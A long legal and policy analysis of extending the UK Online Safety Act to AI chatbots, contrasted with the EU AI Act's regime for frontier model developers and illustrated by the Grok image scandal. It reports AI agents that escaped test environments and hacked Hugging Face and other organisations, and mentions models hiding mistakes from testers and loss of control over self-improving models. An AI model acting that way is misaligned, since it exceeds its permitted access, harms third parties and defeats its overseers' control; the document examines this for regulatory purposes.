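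A separate category spares chatbot providers from rules written for lists of links. Those rules would have applied if ministers had instead widened the definition of a search service to include chatbots. The March memorandum had already argued that chatbots work differently from search engines and social media and need more tailored duties.

The proposals extend well beyond chatbots. The department's release mentions image, video and audio generators and "tools that act on a user's behalf", usually called agents, which can send messages or make purchases, for example. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also lists companion chatbots and code generators among the services now outside the Act, and reports that ministers want targeted exemptions.

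The second purpose in section 216A may prove more important for agents than the first. An agent that opens accounts and moves money for a fraudster could facilitate a priority offence without generating any illegal content, so a duty confined to such content would miss much of what makes the agent dangerous.

The News International calls the services that the government wants to cover "user-facing". If the regulations adopt that limit, the main duties will fall on whichever company offers the product to the public. A developer that runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI does, would have duties for that chatbot but might have none when another firm uses the same model through an API. The department's release refers to services and their providers, but does not mention APIs, downloadable models or duties on companies for training a model.

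The government is due to publish the progress report by the end of December 2026, before the consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and plans to lay regulations in Parliament later in 2027. Once the regulations pass, Ofcom may still have to write guidance and codes, and companies will need time to assess their risks. If these steps take as long as they did under the original Act, regulations in mid-2027 would lead to the first chatbot assessments in late 2028, although Ofcom could move faster by adapting its existing codes.

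### How far ministers could take the power

Section 216A could probably cover an API. An API is available through the internet and generates content, and the definition of an AI service does not depend on whether its customers are members of the public or other companies. Ministers could therefore place duties on the developer that sells access, as well as on the firm that builds the product. They would need to decide who was responsible for a particular reply, since the developer can change the model but may know nothing about the person using it.

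Downloadable model weights are harder to bring under the content law. A website that offers the file is an internet service, but the model generates content later, on somebody else's computer, perhaps with no internet connection. A company that runs the downloaded model as a public chatbot provides an AI service and can have duties, but those duties do not apply to the developer who published the file.

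Ministers might instead argue that the power extends beyond AI services, because its first purpose mentions illegal AI-generated content without requiring it to come from such a service, and the word "include" leaves the list of permitted regulations open. Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, thought the power could permit new offences of possessing or distributing AI tools designed to generate illegal content, according to *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny* (England and Fox, 2026), a briefing for the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament. On that reading, ministers could use the power against someone who circulates a model adapted for making abuse images. Regulating the release of every capable general-purpose model because somebody might misuse it would be a much bigger step. British courts tend to read Henry VIII powers narrowly when their scope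 is in doubt, so a developer would have a reasonable chance of persuading a judge that this went too far.

A model used only inside the company that developed it is even further from the power's purpose. Read literally, the term "AI service" could cover an internal tool that staff reach over the internet, but an American laboratory whose internal model has no users in Britain would probably not meet the test of UK links. A laboratory with researchers in London, such as Google DeepMind, might meet it, and ministers could remove the Act's exemption for internal business services. Even then, the regulations could deal only with risks such as an employee using the model to make illegal images or commit fraud. They could not require the company to show that a model helping to build its successor was under proper control.

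The main limit on section 216A is therefore its link to crime, and this limit applies to public products too. Some dangers of general-purpose models involve no illegal content and no priority offence. A model may give confident but wrong medical advice, hide its mistakes from the people testing it, or act against its operator's wishes. Thieves may steal its weights because the developer's security is poor. Ministers could not use section 216A to set general standards for any of these dangers. They also cannot amend the Act's definition of harm, which covers physical and psychological harm. They can give Ofcom information and enforcement powers only "so far as relating to provision made by the regulations".

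But the power applies to dangerous capabilities more widely than its title, which refers to illegal AI-generated content, might suggest. Terrorism offences are priority offences and the second purpose covers facilitation, so regulations could require a chatbot company to reduce the risk that its model helps someone prepare a terrorist attack, even if each reply would be lawful on its own. Kidron objected that the government's amendment ignored chatbots' willingness to plan crimes, but the enacted text largely resolves that objection for priority offences. Ministers can also widen the power's scope by using a separate power to add offences to the priority list.

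### Ministers rewriting an Act of Parliament

Constitutional critics object more to letting ministers write the rules than to regulating chatbots. Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, wrote in *Round 2* (2026), his first note on the proposal, that the government was "granting itself extremely wide powers" because it thought Acts of Parliament were too slow to keep up with technology.

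England and Fox make this argument most fully. They point out that a court will determine a power's scope from its wording, not from what ministers promised. A House of Lords committee has repeatedly warned that saying a power "includes" certain things does not limit it to them. England and Fox argue that ministers could use section 216A to create criminal offences, impose charges or give themselves further powers to legislate, and that a future government with different aims would inherit these powers.

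They also object to the timing. The government introduced the amendment at the Lords report stage, after the bill had finished its main stages in the Commons, so MPs could consider it only while the two Houses were settling their remaining differences. Parliament will be able to approve or reject the regulations but not change them. Lord Russell of Liverpool, who had served on the committee that examines such regulations, told peers that the quality of much secondary legislation was "lamentable" and that impact assessments were often missing (Parallel Parliament).

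The government accepted in its memorandum that this was a Henry VIII power. It said ministers did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties into the bill and, without the power, would have to wait for another suitable bill. It argued that the two purposes constrained the power and that most of what it allowed resembled duties Parliament had already approved. Lord Hanson reminded peers that they could also reject the regulations.

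The claim about speed is only partly convincing. England and Fox note that a short bill can pass in weeks, or even days, when a government wants it to. The consultation opened more than nine months after the February 2026 announcement, and the regulations will follow in 2027. A bill would have needed the same consultation, so the power may save a few months at the end of the process. Ministers also avoid competing with other departments for time in Parliament, which may have mattered more to them.

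British courts can quash regulations that exceed the power they were made under or breach human rights, but they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. England and Fox warn that even the threat of a legal challenge can delay a policy that depends on regulations. Large AI companies can afford to bring such cases, and the companies that challenged the EU's supervisory fees won because the Commission had used the wrong legal instrument.

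Parliament could have answered much of this objection by setting out the basic duties in the Act and leaving the details to ministers. The duty to assess the risk of illegal content already existed in 2026, and MPs could have voted that year to apply it to chatbots. The case for regulations is stronger for definitions and exemptions, because the products change every few months and a mistake in an Act may take years to correct.

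### Privacy and free expression in one-to-one conversations

People tell chatbots things they would not post on a social network, such as symptoms, debts, sexual fears or thoughts of suicide. A provider that must reduce illegal output may record and examine more of these conversations. It may also make its chatbot refuse borderline requests, since providers are seldom fined for refusing. A novelist researching an extremist character and a widow trying to understand her husband's suicide could lose access to lawful answers.

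Supporters of the extension can reply that companies could do most of the work without reading anyone's conversations. A company can test its model with invented users before release, train it to refuse criminal requests, and filter its output automatically. The extended law would also apply to the output of a commercial product, whereas rules for private messaging affect what people may say to each other. Stopping an image generator from producing abuse images does not interfere with users' right to receive lawful information, because those images are unlawful.

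Ministers can carry over some safeguards from the existing Act. Sections 22 and 33 require social networks and search services to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy when they choose safety measures. Section 216A allows ministers to place both duties on AI providers through regulations, but doesn't require them to. Ministers should impose both wherever they impose the safety duties, because the same regulations will create pressure to over-block.

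The special notices on terrorism and child abuse content are more troubling. Under the present Act, Ofcom can require a user-to-user service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse content in public or private communications, but terrorism content only in public ones. Almost everything a standalone chatbot produces is private. The terrorism power would therefore do very little if ministers copied it unchanged, and adapting it to work on chatbots would extend a scanning power to private exchanges, which Parliament had excluded from it. A change that important should be made in a bill, which MPs can amend.

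How much privacy people lose will depend on the regulations. *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the government's human rights memorandum of 2 March, describes the clause as "a delegated power" to regulate AI services in relation to illegal content. England and Fox argue that open debate in both Houses is a better way to settle questions of privacy and expression than expensive litigation afterwards, and they are right about the terrorism notices.

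### The burden on small firms

The definition of an AI service could cover a vast number of small businesses. A garden centre that adds a chatbot to its website and a student who releases a free revision tool both offer a service capable of generating content, and neither has a compliance department. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer, predicted in February that chatbots would need tailored rules, which would add complexity to an Act he already considered too prescriptive (Pinsent Masons' *'Tailored rules' for AI chatbots 'would add to Online Safety Act complexity'*).

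Kidron, on the other side of the debate, also complained about the scope. She said officials had told her they had drafted it as widely as possible and meant to narrow it later, but could not guarantee which services the final rules would cover. Until ministers decide, neither the garden centre nor the maker of a companion app for teenagers knows whether to prepare.

Exemptions can deal with much of this, and section 216A lets ministers exempt particular kinds of service. The existing safety duties also require proportionate measures, which take account of a provider's size and capacity as well as its risks. A garden centre using a well-tested model to answer questions about roses should have to do very little to comply.

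An exemption based on size alone would be a mistake. A small company can run a companion app that sexualises children or flatters suicidal users, and it may have fewer safety staff than OpenAI or Google. Exempting services by what they do would make more sense, for example assistants that answer only questions about a shop's own products. Ministers would then have to decide what happens when a user persuades the shop's assistant to talk about something else, as people have often done with such tools.

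### Advice that is harmful but lawful

The last objection is that the extension is too weak. Kidron complained that the government's amendment dealt only with "illegal" harms and did not cover coercive behaviour by chatbots. Encouraging suicide or serious self-harm is a crime in Britain, so regulations could cover the worst conversations. But a chatbot can harm someone without producing anything illegal, for example by praising a teenager for skipping meals, telling a patient to stop taking her tablets, or persuading a lonely man that his family is against him.

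The Online Safety Act already recognises some lawful harms to children. Lexology's *Online Safety Regulation 2026* (2026) says that sections 60 to 62 create separate categories of content harmful to children, including material on eating disorders and bullying. Neither purpose in section 216A mentions these categories, and the duties the section lists for AI providers all concern illegal content, fraud or child sexual abuse. Even after the new regulations, a social network could have duties over a user's post promoting starvation that a standalone chatbot would not have if it produced the same words. The two chatbots in the government's comparison would be treated alike on illegal content but still differently on lawful content harmful to children.

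The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which received Royal Assent on the same day, gives ministers a partial answer. It lets them restrict children's access to online services or to particular features of them. England and Fox noted that the power, as the government proposed it in March, could in principle extend to generative AI. The News International reports that the government also plans to ban sexual chatbot interactions with minors and to require breaks for users under 18. Unlike section 216A, the children's Act sets a deadline for regulations. Ministers must lay the first ones within 12 months of publishing a progress statement, or explain why they have not and then lay them six months later, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*.

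That power has drawn the same constitutional criticism as section 216A. Hall (2026) described it as the government "legislating at speed to allow itself to legislate at speed". Limits on access are also a blunt way to improve a chatbot's advice. A ban on sexual conversations and a compulsory break would not stop it from giving a 16-year-old a dangerous diet in the first ten minutes. PoliticsHome's *Cross-Party MPs And Peers Demand Stronger Regulation Of AI Used By Children* (2026) reported that on 9 December, the day after the consultation opened, a cross-party group of MPs and peers published an open letter demanding stronger regulation of the AI services children use.

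Ministers have a reason to restrict only illegal content for adults, since few people want Ofcom to decide which lawful opinions a chatbot may express. In 2022 the government removed planned duties on "legal but harmful" material for adults from the Online Safety Bill, after critics argued that companies would respond by deleting lawful speech.

But that argument was about posts written by people, and it applies less well to chatbots. When a company's product tells a customer to double her dose of a medicine, the company can correct the answer without depriving another user of a chance to speak. This is closer to a faulty product or negligent advice, where the law has long held businesses responsible for harm that involves no crime. A duty to take reasonable care over medical answers, for instance, could leave political opinions alone. Ministers cannot create such a general duty under section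 216A, because careless advice is usually neither illegal content nor a priority offence, so Parliament would have to pass another Act or rely on laws that Ofcom does not enforce.

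## The view that model developers need a separate legal regime

Some people would limit content law to content and write a separate law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Closing the gaps in the Online Safety Act would not satisfy them. The Act's duties, and any that ministers add under section 216A, depend on what people may encounter on a service or how they may use it to commit a crime. But a developer can create a serious danger before it has published anything or signed up any customers.

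### Risks that arise without any published content

A model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them has that ability as soon as its training ends. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said advanced AI can create such exploits in minutes or hours. A major vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market. A criminal who obtains an exploit in a private session has no reason to post it online, so a content regulator might learn what the model can do only after attacks begin.

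Another danger is that someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on other computers and retrain it to stop refusing criminal requests. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy or switch it off. The Online Safety Act has no rule about how well a company must protect its model weights, because users of a service never encounter them.

A developer can also test its model badly. It decides which dangers to look for, how hard to try to provoke them and what result would delay a release. Content law requires each regulated service to assess the risks to its own users, but the service may do this months after the developer made these decisions and may be unable to repeat the tests.

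Agents can do harm without producing any content for people to read. For example, an agent can break into a company's network by running programs and signing in to other computers.

Developers also use their most capable models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before its release. Researchers worry most about the internal use of models for AI research. If models design and train their successors, people may lose the ability to understand, check or control the results.

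The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Agents have already broken into other organisations' systems, but runaway self-improvement is still a forecast. Pistillo notes, however, that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for models that can automate AI research.

The case for regulating developers directly is stronger because problems are easier to fix before a model is released. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot get them back, whereas a social network can delete a harmful post. If a regulator finds a weakness before release, the developer can fix it once. After release, the regulator may have to pursue hundreds of firms that use the model, most of which can't retrain it.

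A separate law could also better protect free expression. Content regulators have to be cautious because their decisions affect what people may lawfully say and read. Rules on securing model weights or reporting failed tests rarely affect speech, and a government with proper rules for developers has less reason to stretch a law about speech to cover them.

### Which developers the EU's AI Act covers

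The main working example is the chapter on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the scope and definitions as they stood after legislators revised the Act in July. The chapter applies to a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The provider can be based anywhere. Supplying a model for free counts if it is part of a commercial activity, so the definition can cover published weights as well as a paid API. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there, according to The Next Web.

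A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider places it on the market. This definition does not depend on whether the model searches the web or whether a second user can see its replies, the two factors that often decide whether the British Act covers a chatbot.

All providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* describes as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the technology improves.

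Because capability is hard to measure, the Act also uses computing power as a proxy. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

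According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that its model will meet it, and may argue that the model does not belong in the class. The notice can therefore be due before training has finished. Content regulators have nothing similar, because their laws apply to a service that people can already use or that a company is about to change.

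The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the duties that come with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
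- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber-attack.

These duties cover most of the dangers that content law leaves out. In its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission says the duties address risks linked to chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

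A voluntary code of practice explains the legal duties in more detail, and following it is one way for a provider to show that it complies. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and names Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but can expect more requests for information.

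### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

The European Commission can require access to much more than the product a customer sees. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this may include the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to every level of access the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging so that the company cannot watch how evaluators test its model. Before asking for access, the Commission can question the provider about internal testing and safeguards,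 a step described in the European Commission's *Article 92*.

If the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach. Christoph gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

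Before its powers over model developers began, the Commission relied on voluntary access, which let Anthropic decide when to share its Mythos model. The Commission wanted access in spring 2026, after the model had raised fears about cyber-attacks. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber-security agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began. Anthropic agreed to share the model in June, after months of requests.

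### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later, Anthropic said its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began.

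Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said in October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The European Commission says its scientific panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents.

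On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that officials wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

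The companies may have a strong defence. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or enters service, and a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute confirms that this includes work on commercial products. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, though that would be hard to claim for a model meant for sale. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company is still using for research or prototyping before release.

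Article 2(8) does not protect testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, in which a company tries out a system outside the laboratory to gather data. An agent that escapes from a closed test was never supposed to be in such a trial. This would weaken an argument by the Commission that the test lost its protection because the agents reached the real world.

Article 55 offers a better argument, because it requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development. Pistillo points out that the code of practice has providers assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the companies can reply that Article 55 applies only to activities the Act covers, and Article 2(8) excludes pre-release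 testing.

Much may depend on whether the companies had already released the models they were testing. If a model was already on sale, the exemption for work "prior to" release should not apply, and it would be strange if the duty to manage its risks stopped whenever staff ran another test on it. If the company had never released the model, the Commission would need to show that the company had already put it into service in some other way.

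Pistillo argues that internal use can count as putting an AI system into service, and that a model inside such a system then counts as on the market. But the definition of putting into service refers to a provider's "own use in the Union", which may not cover a test in California. Pistillo suggests that the Act could also apply when people in the EU use the output of a system running abroad, but accepts that the whole question remains open. On the Act's wording, the companies probably have the better case for unreleased models and the Commission for released ones.

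The duty to report serious incidents may not help much either. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If an agent escaped and entered a company's network but did little damage, the incident could fall outside that definition, even though it revealed a serious failure of control.

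The EU's separate regime may therefore be weakest at the stage where its supporters most want one. That is a fault in the drafting more than in the idea. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, as Pistillo notes. The EU could add similar words to the AI Act, but an equivalent change to a content law would be much odder, because the law would have to cover activity with no content and no users.

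### What Ofcom could have asked in the same case

Ofcom can demand information only for its online safety functions. If OpenAI or Anthropic runs a regulated service, Ofcom can ask about the risks of that service, but an agent in a closed test is not part of that service.

| Question | The Commission under the AI Act | Ofcom under the Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agent get out? | Can demand documents and explanations, unless the research exemption applies | Can ask only if the answer bears on a service it regulates |
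| What else can the model do? | Can evaluate it, with access to weights and source code | Has no duty to enforce on an unreleased model |
| Could someone steal the weights? | Can enforce a duty to secure the model and its infrastructure | Has no matching duty to enforce |
| What happened to the victims? | Has asked whether the agents hit EU organisations | Can ask a regulated platform how an attack affected its users |
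| Can the regulator stop the model? | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it | Can act against a regulated service, but not a model in testing |
| What is the maximum fine? | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | 10 per cent of turnover or £18 million, but only for breaches of the Act |

Hugging Face is a platform where users share files and comments, so it may well be a user-to-user service under the British Act. If an escaped agent had uploaded illegal material there, Ofcom could have asked Hugging Face what it did about the material. In that case, content law would have imposed duties on Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, but not on the company whose agent escaped.

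The European Commission's choice of law also supports this view. The Commission enforces both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, so it could use whichever suited the case. It sent its questions through the AI Office. Although the Commission has wide experience of content regulation and the Digital Services Act allows higher maximum fines, it still needed the AI Act to ask how a laboratory contains its models.

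### The debate in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not passed such a law. The AI minister has answered that existing regulation covers AI sector by sector, but this approach works badly for a danger that arises before a model is used in any sector.

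A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has indicated that agreement on international principles should come first. That order has some merit, because the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, they can move their work between countries, and a British law that differed from everyone else's might achieve little. But principles, including the five that Britain set out for AI in 2023, do not let anybody demand a document or inspect a model.

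Ministers have been readier to legislate about other technology outside content services. In a statement to Parliament on 8 September 2026, recorded in Hansard, Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, promised an Act to make major technology companies build protections for children into phones and tablets. Apple and Google had offered changes after three months of talks, but she said these did not meet the scale of the crisis. Her statement concerned nude images of children, not frontier models, but her reasoning suits the case for an AI bill because she wanted to place a duty on the companies that design the product rather than rely on their promises.

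For frontier models, Britain relies largely on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their dangers. Ministers set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without an Act of Parliament, which they could do because it examines what companies choose to share. No Act lets it demand a model, enter a laboratory, delay a release or fine a developer, and ministers would need legislation to give it those powers.

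The institute can be useful without enforcement powers. Developers may speak more frankly to testers who cannot punish them, and may share a model earlier. But a company that expects a bad result can refuse access, limit it or offer it too late to affect the release. If one of the summer's break-ins had happened in London, the institute could have offered to help investigate and the company could have declined. A bill could keep the institute as a technical adviser and give the enforcement powers to another body, which would preserve some of the developers' frankness.

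### Replies from defenders of existing regulators

The most practical reply is that a new regime takes years. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine a model developer until August 2026. Its proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators added one during the negotiations. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from its scientific panel during the year when the duties applied but it lacked full enforcement powers.

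A British bill could take less time than the AI Act, which also bans certain practices and regulates high-risk uses in many industries, because it could cover only a few developers and a short list of duties. Extending content law is not especially quick either, since providers of standalone chatbots may not complete their first risk assessments until late 2028. But a separate bill introduced in 2027 would probably not produce enforceable duties before then, and regulators would have to use their existing powers in the meantime.

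New rules may also become outdated quickly. A threshold based on computing power will miss dangerous models if developers learn to get the same abilities from less training, and may catch ordinary ones as computers become cheaper. The EU had to revise the AI Act before all of it was in force. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the July amendments postponed the duties on high-risk systems. But legislators anticipated part of the threshold problem by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate models below it. Content law has aged too. Under the British definitions of 2023, how a chatbot is classified already depends on whether it searches the web.

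Critics also worry about duplication. A social network's chatbot could be subject to content law, developer rules, and data protection or financial regulation, each requiring a slightly different risk assessment. The EU has reduced this problem by having the Commission's AI Office enforce the AI Act's transparency rules for AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines, which the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act. Britain would need a similar arrangement.

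The duplication argument is much weaker against rules on model weights and pre-release testing, because content law does not cover either. Other laws cover parts of the problem. Hacking is already a crime in Britain, for example, but the offence depends on what a person knew and intended, so it is poorly suited to cases where an agent breaks into a network without being told to.

Existing regulators do have an advantage in staff and experience. Agence Europe reported that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph considers the office under-resourced and cites a recommendation that the team supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 people by 2030. The Commission's Digital Services Act team had more people and could draw on years of competition enforcement. It opened its first formal case, against X, within months of the law applying to the largest platforms.

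However, those cases produced no fines in their first year. Ofcom's maximum penalty is more than three times the AI Act's as a share of turnover, but Ofcom can impose it only on a company that has broken a duty. No duty in the Online Safety Act concerns how a developer contains an agent during a test, so Ofcom could not fine a developer for poor containment even if it had more staff.

Fining American companies is also politically risky under either kind of law. The Next Web notes that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms. A British regulator that fined OpenAI could expect a similar reaction.

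The staffing argument is more about who should enforce the rules than whether Parliament should write them. Parliament could pass a separate law for developers and ask Ofcom to enforce it, much as the Commission enforces two laws. Ofcom would keep its investigators and its experience of dealing with large technology companies, but it would have to compete with developers to recruit people who can evaluate a frontier model.

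## Whether a private chatbot answer counts as regulated content

A chatbot's reply to one person usually falls outside the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. People who favour relying on existing powers can accept this if the other duties deal with most of the harm, while those who want to extend the law think the gap is too dangerous to leave open. In January 2026, a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into X, gave both sides a real case to argue about.

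### The images and Ofcom's first response

xAI, a company in the same group as X, develops Grok and offers it in several forms. Grok has its own account on X, and members can tag it in a public post and get a public reply. They can also talk to it privately inside X, or use the separate Grok app and website that xAI runs.

Reports emerged in late 2025 that people were using Grok to "undress" women and children in photographs, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. A user needed only a picture and a few words. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and reports that people made at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images with Grok and spread them on X.

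Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting people in Britain. X and xAI both replied by the deadline. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content, and reassessed it before making significant changes to the service. The investigation would also cover what X had done to stop people seeing intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, how quickly it took such material down, and whether it protected children from pornography.

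X first warned its users, threatening consequences for anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" in an early January statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 14 January it announced changes to the product. DW reported that xAI had restricted image editing and stopped users from generating pictures of people in revealing clothing where this is illegal, though X did not name the places. Ofcom welcomed the changes the next day but continued its investigation.

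X announced these changes nine days after Ofcom first contacted it and long before any finding. This supports the view that existing powers can work quickly when a social network is involved. But Ofcom's actions do not fully explain the changes. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that California and other authorities were opening inquiries at about the same time.

### Why Ofcom could not investigate the standalone service

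When Ofcom opened the X case, it was also considering whether to investigate xAI as the provider of the standalone Grok service. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by that service, because the illegal content duties generally do not cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet and that other users cannot see.

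If a man uses the standalone Grok app to remove a colleague's clothes from a photograph of her and keeps the result to himself, xAI has no duty under the Act to prevent, detect or delete the image. If he posts the same image on X, it becomes user-generated content and X's duties apply.

Before 6 February 2026, it was already a crime to share an intimate image of someone without consent, or to possess one of a child. Since that date, it has also been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. The man in the example therefore commits an offence as soon as he makes his request, but the company that fulfils it has no duty under the Online Safety Act to refuse.

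Under existing law, the duties on platforms apply once an image spreads, which doesn't help a woman whose former partner threatens her with an image he has never posted. xAI can also block a type of request for every user, whereas each platform has to find the copies that people upload to it.

Thirteen days after Ofcom's statement, the government promised to extend the illegal content duties. The Grok case is the strongest evidence for doing so, because the Act did not let Ofcom investigate even though it was willing to act and the images were plainly criminal.

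In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, Rei-Anderson (2026) doubts that an extension alone would achieve much, because Parliament designed the Act to limit the spread of content. When a social network assesses its risks, for example, it must consider how easily, quickly and widely people may spread content through it. An image that stays with one user does not spread, so a chatbot provider could honestly record a low risk on that measure. The assessment must also consider the service's algorithms, which might include a chatbot's model, but the Act does not define "algorithm".

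This is a good reason not to add chatbots to the list of user-to-user services without changing the duties. It is a weaker reason to oppose the separate category of AI services that ministers proposed in December 2026, provided the new duties cover what a chatbot will generate as well as how its output spreads.

### Who is responsible for the Grok account's posts

Ofcom's announcements refer to people using the Grok account on X to create and share the images. The account's replies are public, so the gap for private answers does not apply to them. X might still escape responsibility for the replies because its illegal content duties concern user-generated content, and section 55 of the Act does not treat a bot as a user if the provider or someone acting on its behalf controls it.

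Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* argues that posts from an account the provider controls are not user-generated content, whether a chatbot or a person writes them. The UK Act gives this strict reading some support, because its definition of a user excludes people acting in the course of the provider's business. If an X employee posted an illegal image from a company account, that image would not be user-generated content either.

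But the UK Parliament also said that content a user makes by applying an automated tool counts as that user's content. In the reported cases, an X user typically supplied or chose a photograph and told Grok to remove the clothes. On a natural reading, that user applied a tool, so the image can be the user's content even though Grok itself is not a user.

This seems the better reading for the undressing images. In its warning to people who prompt Grok, X also assumes that the prompter is responsible, although a company's statement cannot settle what an Act means. The argument is weaker when the member contributes less. If a member asks the account an innocent question about a photograph and gets an illegal image in reply, it would be odd to say that the member generated it.

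The answer also depends on whether X's provider, X Internet Unlimited Company, controls the Grok account, either directly or through someone acting on its behalf. If X argued that xAI ran the account independently, it might make its position worse. Grok's functions include interacting with members' posts, so an independent Grok account could qualify as a user, and everything it posted could be user-generated content. X would do better to accept that it controls the account and argue that the people who prompt Grok do not generate the images.

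Ofcom has not publicly answered this question. Its February statement describes user-generated content as content "shared by users with each other", which does not make clear who is sharing when the Grok account posts a picture at a user's request. Taylor Wessing (2026) understands the investigation to be about X's duties over user-generated content. Simmons & Simmons consider Grok within X "clearly in scope". They are right that X is a regulated service, but that does not determine whether the Grok account's posts are user-generated content.

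Ofcom may be able to decide the case without settling this question. A Grok image that a member downloads and reposts is user-generated content under any interpretation. Ofcom could also find that X failed to reassess its risks before giving members an image editor, since such a tool makes illegal posts more likely. Or it could find a breach of the section 10 duty to manage the risk of priority offences, which does not depend on whose content the images are. Any of these findings could lead to a large fine and still leave other networks unsure whether they are responsible for what their own chatbots post.

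### Where Ofcom's case stands

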